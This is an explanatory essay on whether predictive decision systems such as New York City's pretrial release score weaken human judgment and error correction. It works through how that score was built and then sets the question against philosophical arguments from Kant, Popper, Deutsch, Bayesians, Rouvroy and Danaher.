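# Whether automated prediction undermines independent judgment and the correction of errors

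## What predictive decision systems do, and what criticism is

A predictive decision system learns from past cases to forecast an outcome for a new case, and the forecast guides or determines a decision. Lenders use such systems to forecast who will repay, hospitals to forecast which patients will develop sepsis, and schools to forecast who will drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers systems ranging from a regression on a few recorded facts to a large language model trained on text. It cites a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lived in places where courts used such tools before trial.

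The dispute about these systems concerns both their accuracy and their effect on how people correct mistakes. Since the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that set reason and open argument against inherited authority, many writers have credited progress to people proposing explanations, criticising them and correcting the mistakes they find. Critics fear that officials who act on forecasts stop doing this. Defenders answer that human judgment is full of mistakes, and that people can catch many of them with statistics. Following one system from its data to its decision makes both claims easier to weigh.

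### A bail decision, step by step

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides at a first hearing, the arraignment, how the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the person on recognizance (a promise to return), order supervision, set bail or order detention. Judges across the United States make millions of jail-or-release decisions a year. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that these decisions depend on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. New York law limits the prediction to whether the person will come back to court.

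Since late 2019, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit that interviews people in police custody before arraignment, has given judges a score built for this purpose. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, describes how the two organizations made it.

The developers started with about 1.85 million arrest records from 2009 to 2015. They removed duplicates, incomplete records, cases that ended at arraignment and the most minor charges, which left 1,000,169 cases. They built the model on half of the cases from 2009 to 2013 and set aside cases from 2014 to test it.

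Next they needed a label, the recorded outcome the system learns to predict. They used "failure to appear", meaning that the defendant missed a required hearing and the court issued a warrant that it did not put on hold. They couldn't tell from the records which defendants had come back voluntarily soon afterwards, so a man who overslept could get the same label as one who fled the state.

Then came the model. The two teams constructed about 2,000 candidate factors from criminal records and interviews, and ended with eight, among them recent warrants, pending cases, time at the last two addresses and having a phone. They fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

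log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of missing court, each x is 1 if some fact is true of the defendant and 0 otherwise, and each b is a weight that the fitting procedure adjusts until the formula matches past outcomes well. A warrant within the past year received a weight of 0.738, which multiplies the odds of missing court by about 2.1 (e to the power 0.738) compared with having no warrant in the past five years. The developers then scaled and rounded the weights into whole points so that anyone in the courtroom could check the sum.

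The result is a risk score, the number that a system gives a person or case. New York's runs from 0 to 25, and a high score means that the person is likely to return to court. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) shows how the score is calculated. Suppose a man had a warrant eight months ago, has one pending case, has spent less than three years in total at his last two addresses, owns a phone and has no convictions. He starts with 25 points and loses 6 for the warrant, 3 for the pending case and 2 for the addresses, which leaves 14. The agency estimates that 62 of every 100 people who score between 12 and 15 make all their court appearances. In 2020 the developers put that figure at 71, although the scoring rules have not changed since then.

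Before his score of 14 can lead to a recommendation, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes. The developers' rule was to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the number of failures to appear. In a sample of 70,597 cases from 2014, defendants facing misdemeanor charges had failed to appear 5,648 times. A cutoff of 24 gave a projected 1,437 failures among those it would release, a cutoff of 5 gave 7,001, and a cutoff of 12 gave 5,836, so they chose 12. They set a separate cutoff for each level of charge because they projected that a single cutoff, which they had considered first, would raise failures to appear by 41% among people facing violent felony charges. For a score of 14, the agency recommends release on recognizance if the charge is a misdemeanor and "consider all options" if it is a felony.

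Judges still make the decision, and they often depart from the system's recommendation. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The agency's assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override, but the term may imply more deliberation than some of these decisions involved, because Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had considered the score.

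### Choices that come before the prediction

People make most of the choices that shape the number before the formula produces it. The most consequential choice is the label, and other places have chosen differently. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which covers three outcomes. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an initiative that supports the tool's users, lists them as a missed hearing that prompts a warrant or similar response, any new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. An arrest records what the police did, which may not match what the defendant did.

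A similar gap between the concern and the label appears well outside the courts. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, set the two side by side for eight systems, including these:

| System | What the decision-maker cares about | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
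| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a high-risk health programme |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

The mismatch matters a lot for ImpactPro because sick people who have trouble getting care incur low costs, so a model that predicts costs correctly will rank them as healthier than they are.

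Developers also decide which past cases to learn from. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the makers of the Public Safety Assessment collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. A jailed defendant cannot skip court, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The New York teams estimated the missing outcomes when they calculated appearance rates. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) tested five ways of handling such outcomes on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. One assumed that detained defendants would have appeared in court, another that they would have fled. The choice of approach changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did, and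 no data could show which approach was correct.

Setting a threshold is also a policy decision, and it can affect recommendations more than the accuracy of the score does. A standard measure of accuracy for such scores is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. New York's previous tool, from 2003, reached 0.670 on the 2014 cases, and its replacement reached 0.677. The agency recommended about 35% of defendants for release under the old tool, compared with 88% in recent years. Little of that increase can come from better prediction, though part of it may come from changes in who comes before the courts.

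Some officials keep the forecast formally separate from the policy. The Public Safety Assessment produces scores but no recommendation. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains that local officials must write their own table matching scores to conditions of release. Anyone who disagrees with the table at least knows that those officials are responsible for it.

### Conjecture, criticism and the correction of errors

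Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* is a well-known early statement of the ideal that critics think is in danger. Kant described most people as immature, meaning unable to use their understanding without someone else's guidance. He blamed laziness and cowardice, and offered a motto: "Have courage to use your own understanding!" His examples of such guidance were a book that does my understanding for me, a spiritual adviser who serves as my conscience and a doctor who judges my diet. A judge who lets a score settle whether a defendant will return to court would be relying on the score in the same way.

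Kant accepted some limits on argument. An officer on duty must obey and a citizen must pay taxes, but both must be free to publish their objections. He also thought that a person can hardly escape immaturity alone, while a public free to argue will almost inevitably enlighten itself. He believed that no generation may bind its successors to doctrines they cannot correct.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explained why the freedom to argue helps people get things right. He thought that most individuals judge poorly, and that human opinion is tolerably sensible only because a person's "errors are corrigible". Mill insisted that correcting them takes both discussion and experience, because facts need interpretation. Court records, for example, show who missed a hearing, but people still have to work out whether the absent defendants fled, forgot the date or could not leave work. Mill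 concluded that we may rely on a judgment only while the means of correcting it remain available.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, turned this kind of thinking into a scheme with four steps:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's schema, P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory that might solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from the theory, "especially by way of critical discussion", and P₂ is the new problem this attempt reveals. Popper recommended trying several theories at once. He measured progress by how much P₂ differs from P₁. If the new problem is essentially the old one, the theory has only shifted the difficulty. The physicist David Deutsch later built on Popper's work, describing progress as the search for good explanations.

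A conjecture here means an explanation or solution proposed before anyone knows whether it is right. Criticism is the search for reasons or tests that would show a conjecture, rule or decision to be wrong. Error correction means finding a mistake and then changing the belief, decision or rule that contained it, so a complaint that changes nothing does not count.

The scheme might apply to bail as follows. Some released defendants miss court (P₁). Perhaps many of them forget (TT). Officials could test this by reminding half of them and comparing the two groups, while defence lawyers and others look for flaws in the comparison (EE). If reminders work for some people but not others, the next problem is why the others still miss court (P₂), perhaps because of childcare or fear of the sentence. In practice, New York's agency tries to remind everyone whom judges release.

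Building the New York score involved trial and error as well. The developers discarded almost all of their 2,000 candidate factors and tested the rest on cases they had held back. This procedure eliminates factors that predict the label badly, but it cannot show that the label was a poor choice, and it does not require anyone to ask why people miss court.

### Three things that prediction might damage

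"Undermining independent judgment" can mean several things, and arguments about prediction often switch between them. It can mean weakening an individual's judgment, such as a judge's ability and willingness to assess a defendant without the score. It can also mean weakening an institution's ability to find its own mistakes, such as a court system's ability to learn that it was jailing people who would have returned to court. Finally, it can mean reducing a society's supply of new explanations, which depends on people continuing to ask why defendants miss court and proposing answers that others can criticize.

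Harm to one of these need not mean harm to the others. A judge who always follows the score may lose skill while the institution keeps learning, provided that analysts keep checking the score against what defendants do, as they did in New York with cases from 2022 and 2023. Conversely, New York's judges used a lot of independent judgment in violent felony cases, but Goh and colleagues argue that the judges gave too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already took into account. Such independence corrects errors only if someone compares the decisions with their results.

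Kant's officer, who obeys on duty and publishes objections afterwards, shows how a society can keep its critics even where a job leaves little room for personal judgment. Judges can also reason well and courts can audit their forecasts carefully while research into the causes of missed hearings stops because the forecasts seem good enough. Still, the three are connected, because an institution in which nobody can judge a case unaided may have nobody left to notice that the forecasts have gone wrong.

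### Three positions and five questions

Critics hold that acting on predictions displaces conjecture and criticism, which are how people discover that they are wrong. Defenders hold that statistical prediction is one of the best ways to correct human error, because it is consistent and people can check it against outcomes. A middle view is that deference to a more accurate system is reasonable under some conditions but not others. Deference here means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own or giving it more weight.

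The disagreement turns largely on five questions:

1. Do people notice when a system is wrong?
2. Do people who rely on a system lose the skill to judge without it?
3. Do predictive systems produce the evidence that would show their own errors, even when acting on a forecast changes the outcome?
4. Can officials and the people affected get a wrong prediction corrected?
5. Can machines take over conjecture and criticism themselves?

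## The argument that progress needs explanation and criticism, not prediction

The critics argue that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, and that no number of past cases can substitute for these. On this view, an institution that replaces explanations with forecasts may get many decisions right but lose the ability to find out why the others went wrong.

### Popper's case against induction

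Induction means inferring a general rule, or the next case, from past cases. A risk score looks like a clear example, since it applies a pattern in past arrests to a new defendant. The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that however many sunrises people have seen, it does not logically follow that the sun will rise tomorrow. Defending induction by its past success is circular, because doing so also infers future cases from past ones.

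Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* recounts how Popper turned Hume's circle into an infinite regress. Suppose some principle justifies inferring a law from past cases. The principle can't be a truth of logic, because then inductive inferences would be deductions and there would be no problem. So it must be a claim about the world. To learn that claim from experience, we would need a higher principle, and then another to support that one, without end. Popper gave up induction, but other philosophers kept it even though they accepted Hume's point. Hans Reichenbach, for example, compared the scientist to a man who casts his net in uncharted water because otherwise he will certainly catch nothing.

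He could do so because of an asymmetry in logic. Take the rule "everyone with a phone returns to court". Ten thousand defendants with phones may return without proving the rule, because the next one may stay away, but a single one who stays away contradicts it. Popper concluded that science can manage with deduction alone. Scientists derive a prediction from a theory, check it, and drop the theory if the prediction fails. He called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", but did not mean that it was probably true.

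David Miller, a philosopher in Popper's tradition, argues in *Machine Guessing* (2011) that nobody can generalise from an experience before deciding what would count as a repetition of it, which bears directly on learning from data. Suppose a man misses court on a wet Tuesday, a week after losing his job. This might be an instance of a rule about rain, unemployment or Tuesdays, and the event itself doesn't settle which. Hypotheses therefore have to come first, and experience can only exclude some of them. Miller writes, "All that experience can impart is that a mistake has been made."

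Norton thinks that Popper saw a real problem but that his solution is unworkable, because science is inductive throughout. Darwin made few predictions in *Origin of Species*. He argued that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts so well. When the US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution against religious critics, it also listed evidence in the theory's favour, including fossils, shared body structures and DNA. Norton proposes that we stop looking for a universal rule of induction and justify each inference by the facts of the particular case. A chemist can infer the melting point of all pure bismuth from one sample because samples of an element behave alike, but no one can infer how all defendants will behave from one defendant.

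If Norton is right, being inductive does not by itself make a bail forecast illegitimate. The forecast depends on the factual assumption that next year's defendants and courts will resemble those in the records. This conclusion is weaker than Popper's, but it still supports most of the critics' argument, because someone has to know that the forecast depends on this assumption and notice when it no longer holds.

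### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch, who built on Popper's work, thinks that being open to refutation is not enough, because myths can also make testable predictions. His test is whether an explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, sets out this test using Deutsch's own example, a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. The myth correctly predicts a winter every year, but one could replace Demeter with another god, or sadness with anger, and predict exactly the same winters. If winter came at a different time, a small change to the story would cover that too. The modern theory of the seasons is harder to vary because it has few adjustable parts, chiefly the tilt of the Earth's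 axis, and geometry fixes most of the rest.

Deutsch says that such explanations have "reach", meaning that they apply to cases far from those that prompted them. A good forecast may lack this reach and fail for someone who moves to a different place.

Imagine a statistician in ancient Athens who fits a curve to centuries of temperature records and correctly forecasts warm Junes and cold Decembers. A rival uses the tilt of the Earth. The height of the noon sun above the horizon is

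height = 90° − |latitude − declination|

where declination is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead. It runs from 23.4° north in late June to 23.4° south in late December. Athens lies at about 38° north, so its noon sun reaches 75° in June and only 29° in December. Both forecasters get the Athenian seasons right. Now take them to Melbourne, at about 38° south. The statistician forecasts a warm June, and June is cold. The error is obvious, but nothing in the curve indicates whether to blame the thermometer, the year or the place, so the statistician can only collect new records and fit another curve. The rival changes 38 to −38 in the formula and gets a noon sun of 29° in June. The formula also works for cities that have no records at all.

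Elton reports a similar failure from his own research. A model that he and his colleagues had trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy. He concluded that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation, but a few such failures are not enough to support that claim.

Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, makes this point about regression, the technique behind New York's bail score. The weights show which facts count for more, but people still have to work out why. For example, the New York formula includes whether a defendant has a phone. People without phones may miss the court's reminders, or lacking a phone may just be a sign of poverty, which makes it hard to get time off work to attend court.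 The score predicts equally well under either explanation as long as nothing changes, but a city considering handing out phones needs to know which one is right.

How hard to vary must an explanation be? Elton suggests a measure based on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one:

R = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Here F is the family of models under consideration and ε is a small margin. A large set means one could change the model a lot without losing accuracy. Elton concedes that someone has to restrict the family, because enough additions and deletions turn any explanation into any other. The podcaster Joe Walker raised the same difficulty in *Against Bayesianism* when he asked Deutsch by what standard an explanation is hard to vary. Deutsch answered that critics have refuted the rival theories, along with the assumptions behind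 them. By that standard, the quality of an explanation depends on how the argument stands at the time. This is reasonable, but it means nobody can judge that quality from the theory alone.

### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch told Walker that a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, and he calls forecasts that lack one prophecy. He argues that the future depends partly on knowledge that nobody has yet, and that predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power. Even if he had somehow been told it was coming, he might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, and been wrong again, because he could not have foreseen the movement that turned people against nuclear energy.

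Even a forecast of the orbit of Mars would fail if people learned how to move the planet and decided to do it. Deutsch still considers that forecast sound, because we can explain why moving Mars would take an extreme change in human affairs. For similar reasons, he accepts a calculated probability that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth. But he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, because he thinks no explanation could yield such a number.

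A bail score falls somewhere between these cases. Deutsch allows that people in a static society can predict its future if it stays static. The score is similarly conditional, since it gives the proportion of similar defendants who will miss court if the courts, the reminders and the defendants' lives go on much as before. That assumption is sensible for next month's hearings, and there is a rough explanation for it, since habits and institutions usually change slowly. Treating the forecast as a fixed fact about the defendant is much closer to prophecy, because the forecast would no longer hold if someone found out why people miss court and did something about it.

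### Societies that stop asking why

Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, extended the worry to whole societies in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He credited the printing press with helping empirical inquiry displace religious doctrine, and feared that computers would leave people with answers they could not interpret. He wrote that algorithms are mathematical interpretations of data and "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them".

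Kissinger's main example was the board game Go. People had played it partly to learn strategies that might help them elsewhere in life, whereas the program AlphaGo was built only to win, and it did so with moves that no human had thought of. He warned that people might lose the capacity to think things through by "treating a mathematical process as if it were a thought process", and by copying it or simply accepting its results. In The Guardian in December 2025, Joseph de Weck argued that people who let a machine judge for them return to the immaturity that Kant urged people to leave.

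These essays describe a possible loss but do not show that it has happened. Kissinger himself left open whether people could learn the new Go moves. If players study a machine's surprising move until they understand it, the move has given them a new problem to explain, and Popper thought inquiry begins with problems.

Some philosophers also think that predictive models may capture the underlying reality. A standard argument in the philosophy of science holds that the predictive success of our theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) extend this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They argue that its success may well mean that it represents critical aspects of proteins accurately. This is a good reason not to dismiss such models as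 mere summaries, but it is a weaker answer to Kissinger, because people cannot yet understand and criticise a representation spread over millions of numbers. The history of astronomy also shows that a badly mistaken theory can make successful forecasts.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

For many centuries astronomers accurately predicted the positions of the planets while believing that everything circled the Earth. Felin and Holweg (2024) build a thought experiment on this in *Theory Is All You Need*. They imagine a large language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything written up to then. If asked whether the Earth moves, the model would answer from the word patterns in its texts. Those texts overwhelmingly supported Aristotle and Ptolemy, so the answer would be that Galileo was deluded. The model's answers would probably also support astrology, which the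 eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, were responding to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to replace humans with algorithms "whenever possible". They think this advice overlooks what they call data-belief asymmetry. A person can hold a belief that existing data do not support and then produce the data to test it. The Wright brothers, for instance, divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run and what to measure. A system that learns from existing records has no comparable basis for seeking records that do not yet exist.

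The thought experiment shows less than it seems to. By 1633 Galileo had published telescope observations, including phases of Venus that Ptolemy's arrangement could not produce. His view went further beyond the consensus than beyond the available data, so a system that weighed observations instead of counting texts might have favored it. Most educated people of the time had read the same books as the imaginary model and reached the same conclusion it did.

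Brahe's astrology is a problem for the human side too, because he also held a belief that went beyond the evidence, and it was false. Such beliefs are valuable only if someone then tests them, so Felin and Holweg's argument supports criticism at least as much as bold theorising. They also claim that language models can produce new knowledge only by fluke. That claim has not held up, since AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove. Felin and Holweg did allow that future systems might reason in ways they considered unique to humans.

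### Machine learning as conjecture and test

A defender of prediction can accept Popper's whole account and reply that learning algorithms fit it rather well.

Suppose an algorithm must answer yes or no based on three yes-or-no facts. There are eight possible kinds of case, and the records cover six. Four rules match all the records and disagree only about the two missing kinds. If all four rules are equally likely, any guess about a missing case is right half the time. To do better, the algorithm must favour some rules over others before it processes the data. Mathematicians have proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) concludes that machine learning in science cannot be free of theory, because it needs conceptual or theoretical resources to start any inference.

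The search for the asteroid Ceres shows how much those resources can contribute. An Italian astronomer observed it 22 times in 1801 before it disappeared in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an orbit to the observations and predicted where Ceres would reappear. He derived the six elements of his equation from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Without those laws, the 22 points would have been compatible with any number of paths across the sky. Habaraduwa nevertheless presents Gauss's curve-fitting as prediction without explanation, in contrast with Kepler's laws.

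New York's developers made a much weaker assumption of the same type, that each fact about a defendant carries the same weight whatever the other facts are. That is a conjecture, and a poor result on the cases they had held back could have refuted it.

Miller could agree with much of this description, but he thinks it changes nothing. In his view, an inference that goes beyond its premises is either a guess or the use of a procedure that somebody has guessed will suit the task. A learning machine may be well engineered and still be "devoid of methodological significance", because its past successes do not justify trusting it in future. Miller had earlier urged philosophers, in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007), to stop asking what theories are based on and to ask how to expose their shortcomings.

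This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machine learning has vindicated induction, but it also limits what critics of prediction can object to. If a learning algorithm works by guessing and eliminating, its method is compatible with conjecture and criticism, so their objection has to be about which guesses get tested. Training tests the weights but not the choice of label, as the New York score showed. People have to criticise that choice outside the training procedure, and they may have little urge to do so when the model's accuracy is good.

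### Criticism as the comparison of hypotheses

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, disagree with Popper about what criticism is. For them it consists of comparing hypotheses by how well each one predicted the evidence. With two rivals, H₁ and H₂, and some evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

Suppose officials think it equally likely that defendants mostly miss court because they forget or because they fear the sentence. They think reminders have a 0.8 probability of reducing absences if forgetting is the main cause, and 0.2 if fear is. They test reminders and absences fall, so the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of forgetting. Popper's refutation is then the extreme case, in which the evidence had a probability of zero under a hypothesis.

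This approach suits risk scores better than strict refutation does. If a score implies a 62% chance that a man will return to court, neither his return nor his absence contradicts it. Even a long run of absences would be very improbable rather than impossible, so a follower of Popper needs an extra rule for when to count a probability as refuted.

Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem and has no quarrel with conditional probabilities. What he rejects is the idea that science advances by raising our confidence in true theories, since in his view theories do not have probabilities at all. He relies partly on a proof that Popper and Miller published in the 1980s. Any hypothesis H is equivalent to "H or E" together with "H or not E". The evidence E already implies "H or E". Popper and Miller took the remainder, which amounts to "if E, then H", to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. They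 showed that observing E never raises the probability of this part, and usually lowers it:

P(if E, then H) − P(if E, then H | E) = (1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(H|E)) ≥ 0

Suppose H has a probability of 0.2, H implies E, and E has a probability of 0.5. Observing E doubles the probability of H to 0.4, but lowers the probability of "if E, then H" from 0.7 to 0.4. Bayesians reply that this conditional poorly represents what H adds to the evidence. Of its initial 0.7, 0.5 came from the possibility that E was false, which would make the conditional true. Observing E removes that possibility. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives little reason to deny that the evidence supports H.

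A more practical complaint appears in *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a Bayesian's reply to one of Deutsch's talks. It accuses Deutsch of lacking practice in holding several theories at once and acting with reasonable uncertainty over all of them. Judges often need to do this. Deutsch advises acting on the best explanation, the one whose rivals have failed under criticism. That is not much help when more than one explanation has survived. The reply also appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that starts by giving some probability to every hypothesis a computer could express, with more for the simpler ones. No computer can carry it out in full.

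Working Bayesians therefore start from a list of hypotheses that somebody has drawn up, and the theorem only redistributes probability among them. Suppose that most absent defendants had received papers with the wrong date, and that the reminders worked because they gave the right one. The officials would still calculate odds of 4:1 in favour of forgetting. Bayes' theorem cannot add the missing hypothesis, which supports Popper's emphasis on conjecture.

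### Finding a hypothesis inside a forecast

However, a predictive model can help with that missing step. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, economists who had worked on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, showed this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), where they set out to predict the behaviour of judges rather than defendants.

The economists first trained a neural network to predict from a mugshot alone whether the judge would jail the defendant. The image accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. Something in the faces evidently correlated with the judges' decisions, but the network did not show what. So the economists used a second model, which generates realistic artificial faces, to alter a face gradually until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe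 the difference.

People described one face as better groomed, and the better-groomed faces had a lower predicted chance of jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure while holding grooming constant. This time people pointed to how heavy or full the face was, and fuller faces also had a lower predicted chance of jail. Other people then rated real mugshots for both features. Their ratings helped predict judges' decisions, even after the economists accounted for race, other demographics and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied.

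The result is an association, so judges might be responding to something that goes with grooming, such as a settled home life, rather than to grooming itself. An experiment could separate the two. People also had to put the pattern into words before anyone could test it. Even so, the procedure used a model whose only task was to predict, and it produced two hypotheses that specialists had not been considering. This is hard to reconcile with the view that prediction and conjecture are rival activities.

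### What a failed forecast can show

The critics are on firmer ground about what happens after a forecast fails. A prediction O normally follows from a theory T only with the help of further assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments, the conditions and the data:

(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O is false, at least one item on the left must be false, but logic does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and explanatory theories have it too. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, calculated where another would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein replaced.

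A good explanation does not automatically show what to revise, but it does suggest possible sources of error and a way to test each one. Astronomers used the hypothesis that there was another planet to work out where to point their telescopes. A curve fitted to the past positions of Uranus would have exposed the same discrepancy, but they could not have used it to decide where to look.

In New York, the estimated share of people scoring between 12 and 15 who make all their court appearances fell from 71% to 62%, a discrepancy that also needs explaining. Some assumption behind the original figure has probably failed. Judges may be releasing different people, the courts may be recording absences differently, or the developers may have misjudged how jailed defendants would have behaved. The formula has no term for any of these possibilities, but without its forecast nobody would have had the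 71% figure to compare with what happened.

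## The argument that government by prediction avoids criticism

Noticing a bad assumption behind a forecast doesn't correct it unless someone can object and someone with authority has to respond. Several philosophers and legal theorists argue that officials who govern by prediction remove the hearings, meetings and arguments in which a person can change the result by saying, for example, "that isn't why I missed court."

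### Government without a trial

Rouvroy (2013), a legal theorist at the University of Namur in Belgium, makes the most radical version of the argument in *The end(s) of critique*. She uses the term "data behaviourism" for predicting people's behaviour from data alone, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves, and "algorithmic governmentality" for government based on such predictions. Employers, insurers and search engines also govern in her sense, because they shape what other people can do. She gives three reasons why this kind of government is hard to criticise.

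Rouvroy argues first that profiling blurs the line between "reality" and "the world", a distinction she takes from the sociologist Luc Boltanski. Reality is the picture that institutions construct, with its categories and calculated risks. The world is whatever happens, including events that nobody had a category for. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, she takes critique to mean challenging the categories themselves, which people can do when something in the world doesn't fit them. For example, anyone who has met both a defendant who overslept and one who fled can see that "failure to appear" is a crude category. Rouvroy worries that people who know only the data will treat it as the world, and so have no basis for challenging it.

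Her second reason is that profiling makes trials and tests seem unnecessary. A scientific experiment or a court case takes time, and the claim it examines can fail. A profile that a computer updates continuously never undergoes such a test, because whatever happens next becomes more data that refines it. Rouvroy accepts that people check these systems, but she thinks they check only whether a system does the job its owners set for it. Real validation, in her view, needs a standpoint outside the system.

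Finally, Rouvroy argues that profiling acts on people without addressing them as reasoning subjects. Lawmakers tell people what to do and threaten to punish them if they refuse, but people can still think it over and disobey. Someone who governs by profile can instead rearrange a person's surroundings, so that an offer never appears or an alert goes to a guard, without ever asking the person for reasons. Rouvroy doesn't claim that people are fully rational and independent, and she regards the autonomous individual of legal theory as a useful fiction. But she thinks people become subjects partly by giving an account of themselves, and that courts give them a place to do it. She defends the slowness of law, which its critics consider a defect, because it gives people time to contest a rule.

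Rouvroy says that her case does not depend on whether the predictions are valid. Some critics complain about errors, and a developer can answer them with better data. Rouvroy's objection is that people who rely on predictions stop interpreting events, weighing them and arguing about them. A perfectly accurate system would relieve them of even more of this work, so no improvement in accuracy could meet her objection.

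An argument that doesn't depend on the validity of predictions is not enough to settle whether a city should replace a hearing with a score. The city also needs to know how many mistakes the hearing corrects and how many it introduces. If listening to defendants mostly leads judges to make worse decisions, the hearing may still be worth having, but its defenders should know how many people are wrongly jailed as a result.

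Rouvroy's description suits online advertising, where software adjusts what people see from moment to moment. It fits New York's bail score poorly, because analysts have tested the score against what defendants did, and defendants still appear before a judge. The no-free-lunch theorems also contradict her claim that data mining neither presupposes nor tests any hypothesis about the world. That claim is more plausible as an account of how profiles look to the people who use them.

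The legal scholar Adam Harkens replies to Rouvroy that law can still create occasions for critique. Rouvroy allows for this, because she blames a style of government rather than the technology, and says that people could use the same technology to speak and act together. However, she doubts that transparency alone would achieve much. A defendant who can see every weight in a formula gains little if there is no time or place to dispute it, so a legal right to challenge it has to work in practice.

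### Opacity and legitimacy

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, starts from the legitimacy of public decisions. A decision procedure is legitimate if officials have the right to enforce its results. Some philosophers think legitimacy depends only on good outcomes, and others think it depends only on the procedure. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, takes both into account. He points out that if only outcomes mattered, officials could justify treating a witness cruelly whenever that produced more accurate evidence.

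By "algocracy" he means a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He sets aside the secret collection of data, which already had a large literature, and concentrates on opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its results. His model is an argument that the political philosopher David Estlund examined about rule by experts. If some outcomes are better than others, and some people know better how to reach them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because citizens must be able to understand and accept the reasons for the decisions that bind them. Danaher applies the same requirement to machines:

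1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports the second premise with an example from Amazon, which has stocked some warehouses by letting software assign each item to any free shelf. Books may end up beside kitchen appliances, and workers can't find anything unless the software plots a route. They understand that the arrangement is meant to save space and time, but they can't follow it. Danaher fears that public decisions will become just as hard to follow. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, and engineers struggle to interpret rules that a machine has learned from data. New programs also run on top of old ones, so understanding one program isn't enough.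 He argues that people coerced by the state must be able to examine the factors behind a system's results, and that telling them the system generally works is inadequate.

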